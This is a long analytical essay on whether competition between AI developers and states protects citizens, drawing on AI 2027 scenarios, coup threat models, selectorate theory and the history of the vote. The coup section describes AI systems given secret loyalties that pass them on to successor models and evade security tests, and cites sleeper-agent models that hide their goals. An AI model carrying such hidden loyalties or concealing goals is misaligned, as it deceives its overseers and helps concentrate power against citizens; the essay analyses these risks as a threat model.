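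The slowdown ending suggests one way citizens could be safe under a dominant power. In it, Americans get a fair election because the 10 to 20 people at the top disagree and can watch one another. If all the committee members had backed the vice-president, they would have had less reason to share the AI with his opponent, though they might still have feared a leak. No one knows how often a real committee would divide this way, and Kokotajlo and colleagues admit that the ending relies on optimistic technical assumptions about alignment.

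### Three ways to seize a state

A committee of that kind is useful only if no member can act alone. Davidson and colleagues examine how one person or a small group could use AI to take over a state, including an established democracy. They assume AI systems that are better than the best human experts at tasks such as weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking.

A head of state could stage a coup by filling the army and civil service with AI systems that obey a single person, which Davidson and colleagues call singular loyalty. A powerful president could insist that military systems put presidential orders first, despite formal legal limits, and competition with other armies could lead the military to deploy the systems before anyone had added safeguards. After the coup, the ruler could even replace the people who had helped.

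Secret loyalties are harder to notice. A chief executive who has replaced most staff with obedient AI could tell it to make the next models covertly loyal to him, and no other person would need to know. Those models would build the same loyalty into their successors. Eventually, an army could buy robots running on these models that pass every security test and later join a coup. Researchers have already built demonstration models, called sleeper agents, that conceal their goals until they can act on them.

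Davidson and colleagues also worry about exclusive access, in which a few people have capabilities that nobody else can match. These people could design weapons without engineers who might report them, hack the army's existing robots, or search a constitution for loopholes. Exclusive access also makes secret loyalties more dangerous, because outsiders with weaker tools are less likely to find them.

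A second developer would help most against exclusive access. If it sold models nearly as good as the first developer's, newspapers, courts and opposition parties could buy them, and the first developer would lose customers by keeping its best models to itself. A second developer would also help somewhat against secret loyalties, because its engineers would have the skill to recognise them and a commercial reason to expose them, though they would still need access to the suspect model. Buying from several companies is a more dependable protection, because a loyalty planted by one of them would not reach every weapon in the army.

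A second developer would do very little to protect citizens from AI that is openly loyal to a head of state. A president can demand the same obedience from two suppliers, and if one refuses, the other can take the contract. Competition might make it easier for the president to find a willing supplier. Davidson and colleagues consider the risk of a coup significantly higher with a single frontier project, but still serious with several similarly capable companies. They propose a rule that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup, which would be useful with any number of suppliers.

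### Consolidating power within the law

An elected leader may not need a coup to take sole power. Military coups are rare in wealthy democracies, whereas leaders such as Vladimir Putin and Recep Tayyip Erdoğan weakened competitive elections from inside government. A president already commands the armed forces and a bureaucracy that usually follows orders, while a company or a rogue AI system would have to build comparable power unnoticed or win over someone who already has it. One-person rule therefore seems more likely to come from an executive who gradually consolidates power by more or less legal means than from a company that sends out a robot army.

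Rapid progress in AI would help a president who wanted to do this, and might push one who hadn't planned to. It would look like an emergency, in which people expect the executive to decide quickly. Most officials would probably support measures to keep dangerous systems away from foreign enemies and private companies. Courts often defer to the executive on national security, and an action may be impossible to reverse by the time a judge rules against it. The president also doesn't need everyone's active support, as long as each step is ambiguous enough that officials do nothing. A colonel who doubts that an order is legal risks a career by refusing it, and doesn't know whether any other colonel will refuse.

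Hadshar told Qureshi that checks and balances developed over centuries for human speeds and abilities, and may not carry over to AI. The strongest objection to her view is that almost everyone, including many of today's elites, would lose from extreme concentration of power, so they should unite to prevent it. She replies that they may not have time, or may be busy with a war or mass unemployment. They may also mistake a permanent shift in power for ordinary corruption. Some of the people best placed to resist could become so much richer from their investments that they see no reason to.

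History gives some grounds for confidence that democratic institutions will hold, but the record is short. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, the National Assembly voted it down within hours, so a fast check can work. Other democracies have kept their institutions through wars, usually because people expected normal politics to return afterwards. But Chile was also a stable democracy until the 1973 coup. A president who believes that whoever controls AI now will rule for good may be much less willing to hand over power, and may fear what a successor would do with it.

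A second AI company offers little protection against this kind of consolidation because the same president has authority over both companies. A rival state might limit a new autocrat's reach, but it would also give the autocrat an emergency to justify new powers at home. Whether a rival state could give a ruler a reason to protect voting rights is a separate question.

### The case for a leader without rivals

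The best argument for a single leader is that it has time. A developer whose rival is two months behind can't spend six months testing a new system without losing first place. A developer with no rival could run those tests, ask what the public wants and share the technology without helping a competitor overtake it. This spare time is sometimes called slack. *AI 2027* describes a race without it, in which the main argument for keeping Agent-4 running is that DeepCent is two months behind.

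Forethought examines how merging the West's AGI projects into one would affect racing, the concentration of power and security against theft. Merging would reduce racing between Western companies, though perhaps not by much. Teams inside the project could still compete, and even without a merger, a government could slow companies down by regulating them. Separate companies also have reasons to check one another's systems, publish safety research and offer customers safer products.

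Merging American AI projects could help or hurt the United States in its race with China. Developers might build a longer lead by combining their chips, and that lead would let them pause later. But a large project could be bureaucratic and less inventive, and China might respond by merging its own projects or blockading Taiwan. Pausing might also be politically harder, even with a longer lead, if the government had justified the merger as a way to beat China.

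Merging AI companies into one project would concentrate power. The project would have more resources than any of the separate companies, and fewer outside experts could expose wrongdoing. It would have less reason to sell its best systems widely and cheaply, so everyone else would have weaker AI. It would probably also be closer to the government, because several projects would have to share the president's attention. To limit its power, the project could let many companies adapt its models and sell access to them, or accept a ban on political lobbying. Forethought considers such arrangements less robust than competition because the project could later abandon them, whereas a company with competitors has to keep up or lose its business.

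A single project would have fewer systems to protect and more government help with security. But it would also be a more valuable target, so thieves might try harder and sooner. If it grew large enough, it could have more staff and buildings to protect than several smaller projects combined. Forethought thinks a merger is more likely to stop weaker groups from stealing models than to stop China, which has great resources and would then have an even stronger motive.

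Forethought calls the overall effect of merging very unclear, but its best guess is that merging would be bad on balance because it would concentrate power. The judgement depends partly on how likely one thinks a catastrophe from misaligned AI is. Forethought puts the probability below ten per cent, which is lower than many estimates. Someone who put it at 50 per cent might accept a much higher risk of dictatorship in exchange for a longer pause, provided the merger did lengthen it.

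Forethought also expects the quality of either arrangement to matter more than the number of projects. A monopoly with real checks could be better for citizens than several carelessly regulated companies. Hadshar is sceptical of a single "Manhattan Project" for AI. She prefers an international body, modelled on Intelsat, that gives contracts to several competing developers.

### A motive or only an opportunity

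A leader with time to spare has one less reason to hurry, but may not want to use that time for consultation. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the president refuses China's concessions even though OpenBrain's lead has grown. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain regains the lead with half of the world's AI computing. When its AI system lays out options to hold back, race hard or make a deal, the president chooses to race. These decisions are fictional, but a leader who is pulling ahead could plausibly prefer winning to bargaining.

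A leader who fears that a new AI system might kill or depose them has a selfish reason to test it, and without rivals they can take as long as they need. This extra time is a better argument for safety than for citizens' influence, because a ruler could spend it making an AI army perfectly obedient. That would reduce the risk of a machine takeover but leave the population with less leverage than before.

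When one power leads, the motive to share power has to come from something other than rivalry. Some leaders may believe in democracy, and others may fear that their colleagues will purge them next. Davidson and colleagues argue that even the most powerful people have good reason to support protections against coups as long as they don't know who would come out on top. Whoever does come out on top no longer has that reason, so anyone relying on it should try to get the protections in place before one power has a commanding lead.

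Rivals could also create slack by agreement. In 2026 Kokotajlo's team published a second scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*. As Rodriguez and Cox describe it, the United States and China make a verified deal, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a decade of cautious work on alignment and on spreading the technology's power widely. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the team wants several companies in several countries to advance slowly, and Kokotajlo wants AI companies to be open about everything except their model weights. Under such a deal, each country would watch the other and could object if it broke the terms. But the deal would not preserve the leverage citizens have as workers, since in *Plan A* only 8 per cent of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s.

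## Why rivalry between rulers might protect citizens

Rulers with rivals sometimes treat people well to win them over. In the American War of Independence, both sides offered some slaves their freedom in return for fighting. Rivals also give people somewhere else to go, as when a doctor leaves a dictatorship for a country that pays better and doesn't read her letters. And rivals can stop one another from doing harm even when the public does nothing. When a parliament protects its own powers by blocking a president's decree, it also protects everyone the decree would have hurt.

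Rival rulers court citizens only if those citizens have something the rulers can use, and the possibility of citizens leaving changes a ruler's behaviour only if the ruler minds losing them. Rulers can check each other without either condition, but this protects citizens only from abuses that also threaten a rival. For example, a president who reads private letters has little to fear from a foreign government that does the same.

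### Whom a ruler has to please

The most systematic account of courting is selectorate theory, which Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues set out in their 2003 book, *The Logic of Political Survival*. Their earlier, shorter version, *Political Competition and Economic Growth* (2001), assumes that leaders want above all to stay in office. The selectorate is everyone who has some chance of becoming one of the ruler's essential supporters. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support keeps the ruler in power. If some of its members defect to a rival and the ruler can't quickly replace them, the ruler falls.

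Bill Clinton's winning coalition in 1992 was the 43 per cent who voted for him or, strictly, just enough of them to beat George Bush's 38 per cent. Every adult in Iraq could vote under Saddam Hussein, but he depended on the Republican Guard and his own kinsmen.

A ruler can reward supporters with private goods, such as a government contract or protection from the police, which only they receive. Or the ruler can provide public goods, such as clean water, schools and honest courts, which benefit everyone. Private goods cost more with every extra supporter, while a public good costs the same however many people support the ruler. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008), in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, write the total cost as

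pg + Wz,

where g is the amount of public goods, p is their price, z is the amount of private goods each supporter gets, and W is the size of the winning coalition. They take a supporter's benefit to be √g + √z, so that each extra unit of either kind is worth a little less than the one before. If the budget is fixed and the ruler spends all of it on making supporters as happy as possible, then

share of the budget spent on public goods = W / (W + p).

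Suppose the ruler has a million coins and the public good is clinics, which cost 1,000 coins each.

| Supporters needed | Share spent on clinics | Clinics | Coins per supporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | about 10 | about 99,000 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 500 | 500 |
| 100,000 | 99% | about 990 | about 0.1 |

A farmer outside the coalition gets only the clinics, so the number of people the ruler has to please matters much more to him than whether the ruler is kind. A kind ruler with ten supporters could build 500 clinics, but his supporters' payments would fall by about half, and a challenger could offer them more.

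In the full theory, rulers can keep whatever they don't need to spend on loyalty, and that amount depends on the size of the selectorate. Suppose a ruler relies on ten generals, and a challenger can offer each of them 200 coins in the first year. After that, the challenger will choose the ten people he likes best and pay them what the old ruler paid. A general who looks ten years ahead has to consider that he may not be among them. If the challenger chooses from 20 people, the general has an even chance, and the old ruler must pay him about 36 coins a year to keep him. If the challenger chooses from 1,000, the general's chance is one in a hundred, and about 20 coins a year is enough.

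So a ruler who cares only about staying in office should want a small coalition and a large selectorate, which is roughly what a rigged election with universal suffrage provides. The generals would prefer a smaller selectorate, and people outside the coalition would prefer a larger coalition.

In this theory, every ruler always faces a challenger with an offer, but in the first row of the table that offer goes to only ten people. Competition for power therefore helps ordinary citizens only when the competitors need them. Even a free election may not create that need. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues give the example of Indian constituencies where a local patron can deliver a block of votes. Politicians there have to please a few patrons, and the voters get what the patrons pass on.

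### How well the theory fits the evidence

The 2003 book tested these predictions on taxes, growth, literacy, health and many other outcomes, and found that countries with large coalitions did better on nearly all of them. Most of these countries are democracies, so a free press or an independent judiciary might explain the results instead of coalition size. The book tried to address this by controlling for democracy in its statistical tests.

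*Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (Clarke and Stone, 2008) disputes many of the findings about coalition size in the book *The Logic of Political Survival*. Coalition size, the number of supporters a ruler needs to stay in power, largely rises and falls with democracy, and the book's method credited everything the two had in common to coalition size. Its estimates for coalition size were the same as if democracy had been left out. When Clarke and Stone reran the tests with democracy properly included, 28 of 70 results were no longer statistically significant and another five were significant in the opposite direction. The book had linked the largest coalitions to 13.5 extra years of life expectancy, more than four times Clarke and Stone's estimate. They also found that large coalitions went with lower government spending, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

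In a reply the same year, Siverson, Smith, Bueno de Mesquita and Morrow accepted the statistical criticism but presented new tests and maintained that coalition size does predict public goods. *A new indicator of coalition size* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2022) introduces another measure, because the old one came largely from the same data as a standard democracy score.

Comparing districts within one country avoids part of the problem, since they share a constitution and a president. In *Tanzania's Economic and Political Performance*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith calculated how many supporters the president needed in each district under Tanzania's electoral rules. Districts where the president needed fewer supporters got more maize vouchers and road building, which the paper counts as private goods, while districts where the president needed more got better access to health care and more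 homes with electricity. Counting roads as private goods is a bit odd, although road contracts may well be private goods.

How strong the effect is, and how much of it belongs to coalition size alone, remains in dispute.

### Why elites shared the vote

Selectorate theory describes in detail how rulers behave with a coalition of a given size, but why a ruler would ever enlarge the coalition matters more to citizens. Researchers have studied this question mainly in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, when European elites gave the vote to people who had no formal power to demand it.

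*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that elites extended the vote because they feared revolution. In the paper's model, the poor can threaten a revolt only in exceptional years. The rich could promise to share some of their wealth, but the poor know that the promise will lapse once the danger has passed. The vote is harder to take back, so it makes the promise believable. The paper supports the model with the histories of Britain, France, Germany and Sweden. These cases illustrate the theory but don't show how often frightened elites called in the army instead.

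Aidt and Jensen (2014) tested the idea statistically in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, using two samples of countries from 1820 to 1938. It is hard to measure how much a government fears revolt, partly because a well-timed reform can prevent the unrest that would reveal the fear. They therefore used revolutionary events in neighbouring countries as a substitute, and found strong support for the theory, since such events tended to precede extensions of the vote. Domestic arguments about the vote are unlikely to have caused an uprising abroad, so this is better evidence than a simple comparison of riots and reforms within the same country. But a foreign revolution can also spread ideas, so it may have inspired some reformers rather than frightened them.

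*Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (Lizzeri and Persico, 2004) gives rivalry a much larger role. In its model, politicians compete for a small electorate by promising favours to narrow groups, which leaves many members of the elite paying for favours they don't receive. With more voters, favours become a poor way to win and politicians turn to public goods, so a majority of the elite may want to widen the vote even without a threat of revolt. The paper's historical example is nineteenth-century Britain, where towns came to spend heavily on sewers and clean water as the vote spread. This spending fits the theory, though towns might also have built sewers because the rich feared cholera.

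Both sides may be right about different groups of people. In *Conquered or Granted?*, Przeworski (2009) used data on voting rights around the world since the first representative institutions. He found that elites gave the vote to poorer men mainly under the threat of unrest, while women got it when parties expected to gain from their votes. Parties did court women, then, but this required parties that were already competing in elections.

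If fear of revolt explains most of the reforms, they are weak evidence that having several powers protects citizens. People's ability to revolt would have protected them in those cases, and a single ruler can fear a revolt just as much as one with rivals.

Fear of rivals may even lead a ruler to make the country less democratic. Smith (2023) describes a theory in which a leader who mostly fears a mass uprising enlarges the winning coalition, which makes the country more democratic, while a leader who mostly fears a coup shrinks it. Saddam Hussein is an extreme example of the second case. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith recount how he told a meeting that he had discovered a plot, probably an invented one, and read out the names of 68 plotters. Guards removed them one at a time, and 22 were later executed. The people left in the room cheered because they had kept their places.

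Fear of revolt doesn't always lead to reform. A free press and the right to assemble please citizens but also help them organise, so a threatened ruler might grant more of these freedoms or take them away. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith expected the choice to depend on where the government's money comes from. A ruler who relies on taxes needs people to work, and they work better when they are healthy, informed and free to move. A ruler who relies on oil or foreign aid can do without their work.

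They tested the prediction on 108 countries between 1972 and 1994. They counted a government as threatened if demonstrations, riots, general strikes, assassination attempts and revolutions had on balance increased over five years, and looked at freedoms and openness five years later. Among threatened governments with the smallest coalitions, extra oil revenue or aid worth ten per cent of national income was associated with a decline in freedoms and openness of about a fifth of a standard deviation. There was no such effect with large coalitions. In a second test, the same amount of oil revenue was associated with the winning coalition shrinking by only about 0.02 on a scale from zero to one.

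These effects are modest, and Bueno de Mesquita and Smith call their measure of revolutionary threat primitive. Oil also seemed to harm freedoms in countries where the threat was falling, which their theory did not predict. The result is still a reason for caution about the courting claim, because it suggests that pressure from below works best on rulers whose income depends on other people's work. The next section covers whether a ruler with an automated economy would resemble one with oil wells.

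### Armies and the vote

War is the clearest case of rivals needing ordinary people. Before 1918 about two in five British men could not vote, and many of them fought in the trenches. The Representation of the People Act then gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and to many women over 30.

The economists Davide Ticchi and Andrea Vindigni, in *War and Endogenous Democracy* (2008), offered a theory of how this happens. A government can draft men, but it can't easily make them fight hard. It could promise to reward them afterwards, but they may doubt that it will keep its word once the threat has passed. If they are given the vote, they can secure the reward themselves. The theory predicts that democracy is most likely when the foreign threat is moderate. If the threat is weak, the elite concedes nothing. If it is very severe, the elite will need its soldiers for so long that they can trust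 its promise without having the vote.

The theory also applies only when war requires a great many soldiers. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2014) collected data on the armies of 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000. They found that armies became much larger in the nineteenth century because railways could move and supply them. They found little sign that the French Revolution, famous for its mass conscription, was the turning point. In the late twentieth century, precise long-range weapons made mass armies less useful again. So a state's need for its citizens as soldiers seems to have depended on the technology of the time.

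Rivalry between states also led rulers to conscript many men while giving them little or no say in government. The Russian tsars took serfs into the army for 25 years or more and gave them no part in government. Prussia drafted its men while weighting their votes for parliament by the taxes they paid, until 1918. Both states faced dangerous neighbours and needed many soldiers, and for generations they got them by force.

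Whether people gained rights in return for fighting seems to have depended partly on the political power they already had. In the First World War, France drafted men across its West African colonies, and most of them remained subjects without a vote. The inhabitants of four towns in Senegal already had the vote and a deputy in the French parliament, Blaise Diagne. In 1916 he won a law confirming that they were French citizens, in return for military service. France also needed soldiers from the villages, but the villagers had no one in parliament to bargain for them.

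Insecurity can also make rulers greedier. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith cite the economist Mancur Olson's comparison of roving and stationary bandits. A bandit who expects to stay taxes people less harshly than one passing through, because he will also tax next year's harvest. On this argument, a ruler who expects a rival to take over within months has little reason to tax lightly. A secure ruler has a reason to keep people productive, but only while the money comes from their work.

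### Leaving for a better ruler

People who can't replace their ruler can sometimes move to another country. In their selectorate theory, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues predict that people outside the winning coalition will move, if they can, from autocracies to democracies that make it easy to become a citizen. When many people can leave, a ruler who wants to keep them has to offer something close to what they would get elsewhere.

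Rulers can also stop people from leaving. Well over two million people left East Germany before its government built the Berlin Wall in 1961. The state needed its engineers and doctors, so their departure had put real pressure on it, but building a wall was easier than giving people more freedom. A ruler who doesn't need the people who are leaving may be glad to see them go. In 1980 Cuba let about 125,000 people sail for Florida, many of whom might otherwise have made trouble at home.

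People can move their money abroad more easily than they can move themselves. An investor can transfer savings in an afternoon, while a nurse needs a visa, a job and a school for her children. Countries that compete for capital may offer honest courts and secure property, which also help the nurse. They may also cut taxes on capital and make up the lost revenue by taxing people who can't leave. So competition among rulers protects the people who can leave most easily, who are often well protected already.

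Leaving an AI company costs much less than leaving a country, though switching is no protection against a government whose orders bind every supplier.

### The case for many AI powers

Low switching costs are part of the case for what the technologist Ramez Naam calls plural AI. In *Plural AI*, an interview with Superalignment, Naam (2026) argues for spreading AI capabilities as widely as possible because he considers concentrated power the greatest risk. He was born in Egypt under a dictatorship and left at three. His father discovered how much the government had lied to him only when he could read uncensored books in America.

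Naam thinks AI is an information technology, more like the printing press or the internet than nuclear weapons. In the interview he read out a 1501 order in which Pope Alexander VI warned that the press could spread serious evils as well as useful books, and that the Church must therefore keep full control of it. Naam says the pope was right to worry about the Church, since Luther's theses soon circulated across Germany in print. He takes this as a warning about people in power who declare a technology too dangerous for everyone else.

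He argues that more people need good tools to protect their own systems. He expects software defence to win in the long run, but expects intrusions to get worse first because attackers adapt faster than defenders deploy the tools they have. He says many current attacks come from people who trick closed commercial models into helping them, so keeping model weights secret doesn't prevent misuse. He considers several competing companies with closed models much better than a monopoly, and thinks open-weight models reduce the danger further. He also wants AI developers and users to check one another's systems, using one another's systems to do so.

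In a July 2026 essay, Naam contrasts a plural world with a singleton built by the first trustworthy people able to build one. He accepts that a plural world would have accidents and malicious use, and compares its messiness to that of democracy. But he argues that more than a century of history supports the fear of concentrated power, while the fear of runaway AI rests on thought experiments. He therefore says that those who want tight control must provide extremely strong evidence.

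Naam said he would change his mind if an AI model "by itself could pose a material extinction risk". Read literally, this condition would not cover a model that helps a small group of people make a plague, or thousands of models that are individually harmless but dangerous together. Some critics of open models worry about these cases, so they could agree with Naam about the risk a model poses by itself and still disagree with him about releasing it.

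*Multipolar AI is Underrated* makes a more tentative case. It concedes that a world of many powers has serious risks, including repeated takeover attempts and traps in which everyone pursues their own interest and ends up worse off. But it mainly argues that writers have given too little attention to the risks of a single power. An organisation with no outside competitor would attract ruthless people who want to run it. It would probably spend less on looking for deception in its own AI than a whole field of competitors would. And if other countries thought one project was about to take over, they might attack first with their existing weapons.

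The essay suggests several ways to make a world with many powers safer. One model is seL4, a small operating-system core that lets each component reach only the memory it has explicit permission to use, so an attacker who breaks into one component doesn't get the rest. The essay also proposes personal AI assistants that find partners for their owners, negotiate deals and penalize anyone who breaks them. If these assistants could read one another's code, they might cooperate where people would hesitate for lack of trust. The essay comes from the Foresight Institute, which funds such work, and it presents these ideas as starting points.

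The entrepreneur Craig Kaplan goes further. In a November 2026 debate with Shapira, *"Superintelligence.com" Founder's Plan To Get P(Doom) Below 0.01%*, he put the risk of human extinction from AI at ten per cent. He believes the risk would fall below one per cent if millions of people were given a personal superintelligence, and below 0.01 per cent if such systems formed a network, where they could check one another faster than people can think. Shapira pressed him on whether peaceful AIs could survive beside one bent on conquest, and on why the AIs wouldn't cooperate with one another. They reached little agreement.

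These arguments concern mutual checking and broad access, though Naam's remarks on switching also touch on exit. None includes the claim that a company or government would give citizens rights because it needed their support against a rival. A hospital with its own AI may fend off hackers, and a company may expose a flaw in a competitor's model, whether or not anyone wants the public's favour. This could be a strength, since protection that doesn't depend on rulers seeking public support might last after citizens stop being useful to them. But it also means the history of the vote supports the case for several power holders less than its advocates' appeals to history suggest.

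The courting idea appears in a reader's comment on *Multipolar AI is Underrated*. The commenter imagines two superintelligences in conflict, each too strong for humans to defeat. If the two were closely matched, humans could still decide which one won by taking its side, so an AI that wanted their help would have a reason to offer them something. Humans would also need something useful to contribute, and the winner might not keep its promises after the war.

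Access also has to give people more than the use of a product. In July 2026, 25 technology companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, called for wider adoption of open-weight models in an open letter. Truthout's *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* (2026) argues that this could fill society with AI while a few companies still own the strongest systems and the infrastructure. A school that downloads a free model becomes somewhat less dependent on its supplier but still has no say in what the supplier builds next.

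### Dangerous capabilities spread too

The main objection to broad access is that dangerous capabilities spread along with useful ones. A reader of Naam's July essay asked him to imagine a wonderful diversity of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* itself lists this risk first and warns that advanced biotechnology and hacking tools could let many groups threaten civilisation.

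Suppose, for illustration, that anyone with a certain capability has a one-in-a-million chance each year of using it to cause a catastrophe. If five companies have it, the chance of a catastrophe in a given year is about one in 200,000. If a million people have it, the chance is about 63 per cent. This calculation assumes that they act independently and that nobody can stop them. Naam would reject the second assumption, because the million people would also have better defences.

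His reply is more convincing for software than for disease. A software company can send a fix to every customer overnight, even if some hospitals take months to install it. A vaccine has to be developed, manufactured and delivered to many clinics while the infection spreads. Even if AI helped attackers and defenders equally, attackers with a pathogen could still have a long head start.

The first few rivals may provide most of the protection against monopoly, while the millionth holder of a dangerous capability adds very little protection and as much risk as the one before. Something similar may be true inside governments. *Can't coalesce, can't constrain*, a study of dictatorships, argues that a few people who share power with a ruler can check him, but that larger groups find it hard to act together, which leaves the ruler safer.

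Naam considers even several closed companies far better than one, which leaves room for a compromise. Governments could encourage a handful of developers to compete, let almost everyone use most of what they build, and restrict the few capabilities that would let one person kill thousands. That would keep much of the checking on power he wants, but it would also let somebody decide what counts as too dangerous, the power he trusts least.

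## Whether rulers still court citizens once AI does the work

Rival rulers court citizens only while they need something from them, and AI systems that work, fight and administer could end that need. A simple model shows how much citizens could lose even if the rivalry stayed as strong.

### A contest for power

Economists often describe rivalry with a model named after Gordon Tullock. In it, several rivals spend resources to win a prize, none of them gets back what it spent, and each rival's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. The example below applies the model to rulers and citizens, using invented numbers for illustration.

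Suppose n equal rivals compete for a prize worth V. If one of them spends x and all of them together spend X, its expected gain is

V × x/X − x.

Spending one more coin raises its expected winnings by V(X − x)/X², so it stops when that amount has fallen to one coin. Because the rivals are equal, X = nx, which gives

spending per rival = V(n − 1)/n².

If the prize is worth 100 coins, a ruler without rivals spends nothing, two rivals spend 25 each, and four spend 18.75 each. Each of the four spends less because its chance of winning is smaller, but together they spend 75 coins, compared with 50 for the two. In this example, 60 per cent of the spending at first buys citizens' support, through soldiers' pay or better schools, and the rest buys machines. AI then cuts the citizens' share to 5 per cent.

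| Rivals | Each spends | Total | Goes to citizens at 60% | Goes to citizens at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 30 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 75 | 45 | 3.75 |

When technology cuts citizens' share of the rivals' spending to 5 per cent, each of two rivals spends 1.25 coins on them instead of 15. Adding rivals can raise total spending, but never above the prize of 100 coins, so citizens still get less than five coins in total.

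A bigger prize could make up for citizens' smaller share of the spending. If AI made power worth 1,200 coins, two rivals would spend 300 each, and 5 per cent of that would give citizens 15 coins from each rival, as before. But citizens would have far less leverage, because a ruler who lost their support would still have the other 285 coins' worth of effort.

The share of a ruler's budget that goes to people depends on whether AI replaces their work or requires it. If a drone does a soldier's job, a ruler hires soldiers only while they are cheaper than drones. If every drone needs a technician, technicians keep a share of the budget, and that share grows as drones get cheaper.

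The model leaves out revolt and collusion. Its sole ruler spends nothing on citizens, but a real one may keep bread cheap for fear of an uprising. Two rivals could also agree to spend one coin each instead of 25. Each would still win half the time and would save 24 coins. If 60 per cent of the spending reaches citizens, they would receive 1.2 coins instead of 30.

The model also has no elections. In an election, the law sets how much a vote counts, regardless of what the voter's work is worth. As long as somebody enforces the result, a candidate without votes loses, even one who controls a thousand drones. So politicians might keep competing for citizens' support after citizens' labour had become worthless, though they could win it by deceiving voters as well as by pleasing them.

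### What automation takes away

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that governments and companies invest in people who bring them money. Governments build schools partly because educated people pay more tax. Silicon Valley companies competed for programmers by offering free meals and doing their laundry. Such courting lasts only while a programmer is worth more to the company than the software that could replace her. A government that lived off AI profits would likewise have less reason to build schools, as *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) also argues.

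Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, applied similar reasoning to democracy in his 2021 essay *Is Democracy a Fad?* States have existed for about 5,000 years, but democracy has been common for only the last 200 or so. Other trends of that length have reversed, including democracy in ancient Greece and witch-hunting in early modern Europe.

Garfinkel explains the recent change with an argument from Acemoglu and Robinson. Factory owners had less to fear from voters than landowners did. Voters could divide up an estate and farm it themselves, but a car plant is hard to divide, and its owner can threaten to build the next one abroad. Factory owners also gained from schools that trained their workers. And they had more to lose by refusing reform, because crowds gather easily in cities and a stoppage in one factory can halt several others.

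Automation would undo much of this. It would make strikes and draft resistance useless, and it would also give elites more to fear from voters. If most people lived on welfare and a few on investments, the difference would obviously have little to do with merit, and moving money from one group to the other would barely disrupt production. Voters might therefore demand more redistribution just as elites lost their reasons to grant it.

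Garfinkel estimated about a four in five chance that, if people and states still exist in a thousand years, a substantially smaller share of people will live in democracies than today. One reader replied that he had given few examples of reversed trends and suggested staying closer to even odds until someone had counted such reversals. Garfinkel welcomed the suggestion of a count. He also warned that theories about the rise of democracy are very hard to confirm, so the figure is a rough bet.

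Research on why elites shared power in the past may show which lost form of leverage would matter most. Von Knebel (2026) reviewed this research in *Tearing at the Seams*, and he gives more weight to rulers' need for large armies, taxes to pay for wars, and educated workers than to their fear of revolt. Countries where many people own guns are not noticeably more democratic. Libyans had about 15 guns per 100 people in 2007, yet they needed NATO's air power to help them remove Muammar Gaddafi.

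Gun ownership is a poor test of the wider theory, because a general strike can frighten a government without anyone firing a shot. Aidt and Jensen's finding that revolutions abroad were linked to reform at home is also evidence against his view. But if he is right, robot police would reduce citizens' leverage less than automated armies and offices would.

Von Knebel also argues that rivalry between states helped democracies survive. Democracies seem to have grown faster, won more wars and made better use of information than dictatorships. One study he cites found that income per person rose by about 20 per cent after countries became democratic. A dictator with democratic neighbours therefore had a reason to copy some of their practices.

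AI could remove a reason rulers have to court citizens. Soviet planners couldn't process enough information to run an economy from Moscow, but a dictator with good AI might manage it. Robots would fight as reliably for a tyrant as for a parliament, and if AI systems do the research, a free society may lose its advantage in invention. Even the past advantage of free societies is uncertain. Studies disagree about whether democracies innovate more, and democracies may win more wars partly because they are careful about which ones they start.

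Some people will remain worth courting for a while. Von Knebel points to Chinese companies that recruit chip engineers from Taiwan and South Korea. But a country can win that contest by pleasing a few thousand engineers, and selectorate theory suggests that a ruler who depends on so few supporters will give them high salaries and spend very little on public hospitals.

### The record of rich democracies

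Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, is more hopeful, at least about rich countries. He distinguishes quasi-automation, in which AI replaces everyone except highly skilled workers, from full automation, in which it replaces them too. In 2021 he thought quasi-automation more likely. It would leave an educated minority who could still withhold their work, whereas full automation would give all the income from production to the owners of capital.

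In Boix's account, people accept democracy when they expect to gain more from it than from imposing a dictatorship, even though they may lose elections. Inequality makes the rich less willing to accept democracy, because a poor majority may tax them heavily. Growth makes them more willing, because the very rich hardly notice the tax. AI would probably increase both inequality and growth in rich countries. Boix thinks elections can restore the balance, a process he calls re-equilibration. Politicians who fear losing office respond to people harmed by a new technology, for instance by paying for education or restricting the technology.

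The historical record seems to support Boix. He counts 69 democratic breakdowns between 1800 and 2007. About half happened in countries with an income per person below $2,500, and none in a country with more than $10,000. But all those rich democracies needed workers, so their survival can't show whether wealth or the need for workers protected them. The count also ends in 2007. In 2020 the V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research group, classified Hungary as an autocracy that holds elections, although its income per person was above Boix's $10,000 threshold.

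Boix and von Knebel start from the same theory of taxation and reach opposite conclusions. When owners can move their assets abroad, voters can't tax them heavily, so the owners have less reason to oppose democracy. Boix expects digital know-how to be mobile. Von Knebel fears that AI wealth will be tied to computing power and data, and so be hard to move, like an oil field. Both are partly right, since a company can copy model weights to another country within hours but can't move a data centre and its power station. But if owners tolerate elections because the winners can take so little from them, mobility may not help citizens much.

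Re-equilibration also requires politicians who answer to voters. Boix reports that the richest 0.01 per cent of American households gave 10 to 15 per cent of campaign contributions until the early 1990s, and 40 per cent in 2012. He expects AI firms that employ few people to resist paying for education and health programmes that are of little use to them.

AI could also make repression easier. Dictators struggle to tell sincere supporters from frightened ones. Systems that read messages and recognise faces would help them do this and let the police arrest a few organisers before a crowd gathers. Boix expects strong democracies to limit such uses by law and existing dictatorships to become harder to remove.

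### What oil states give their citizens

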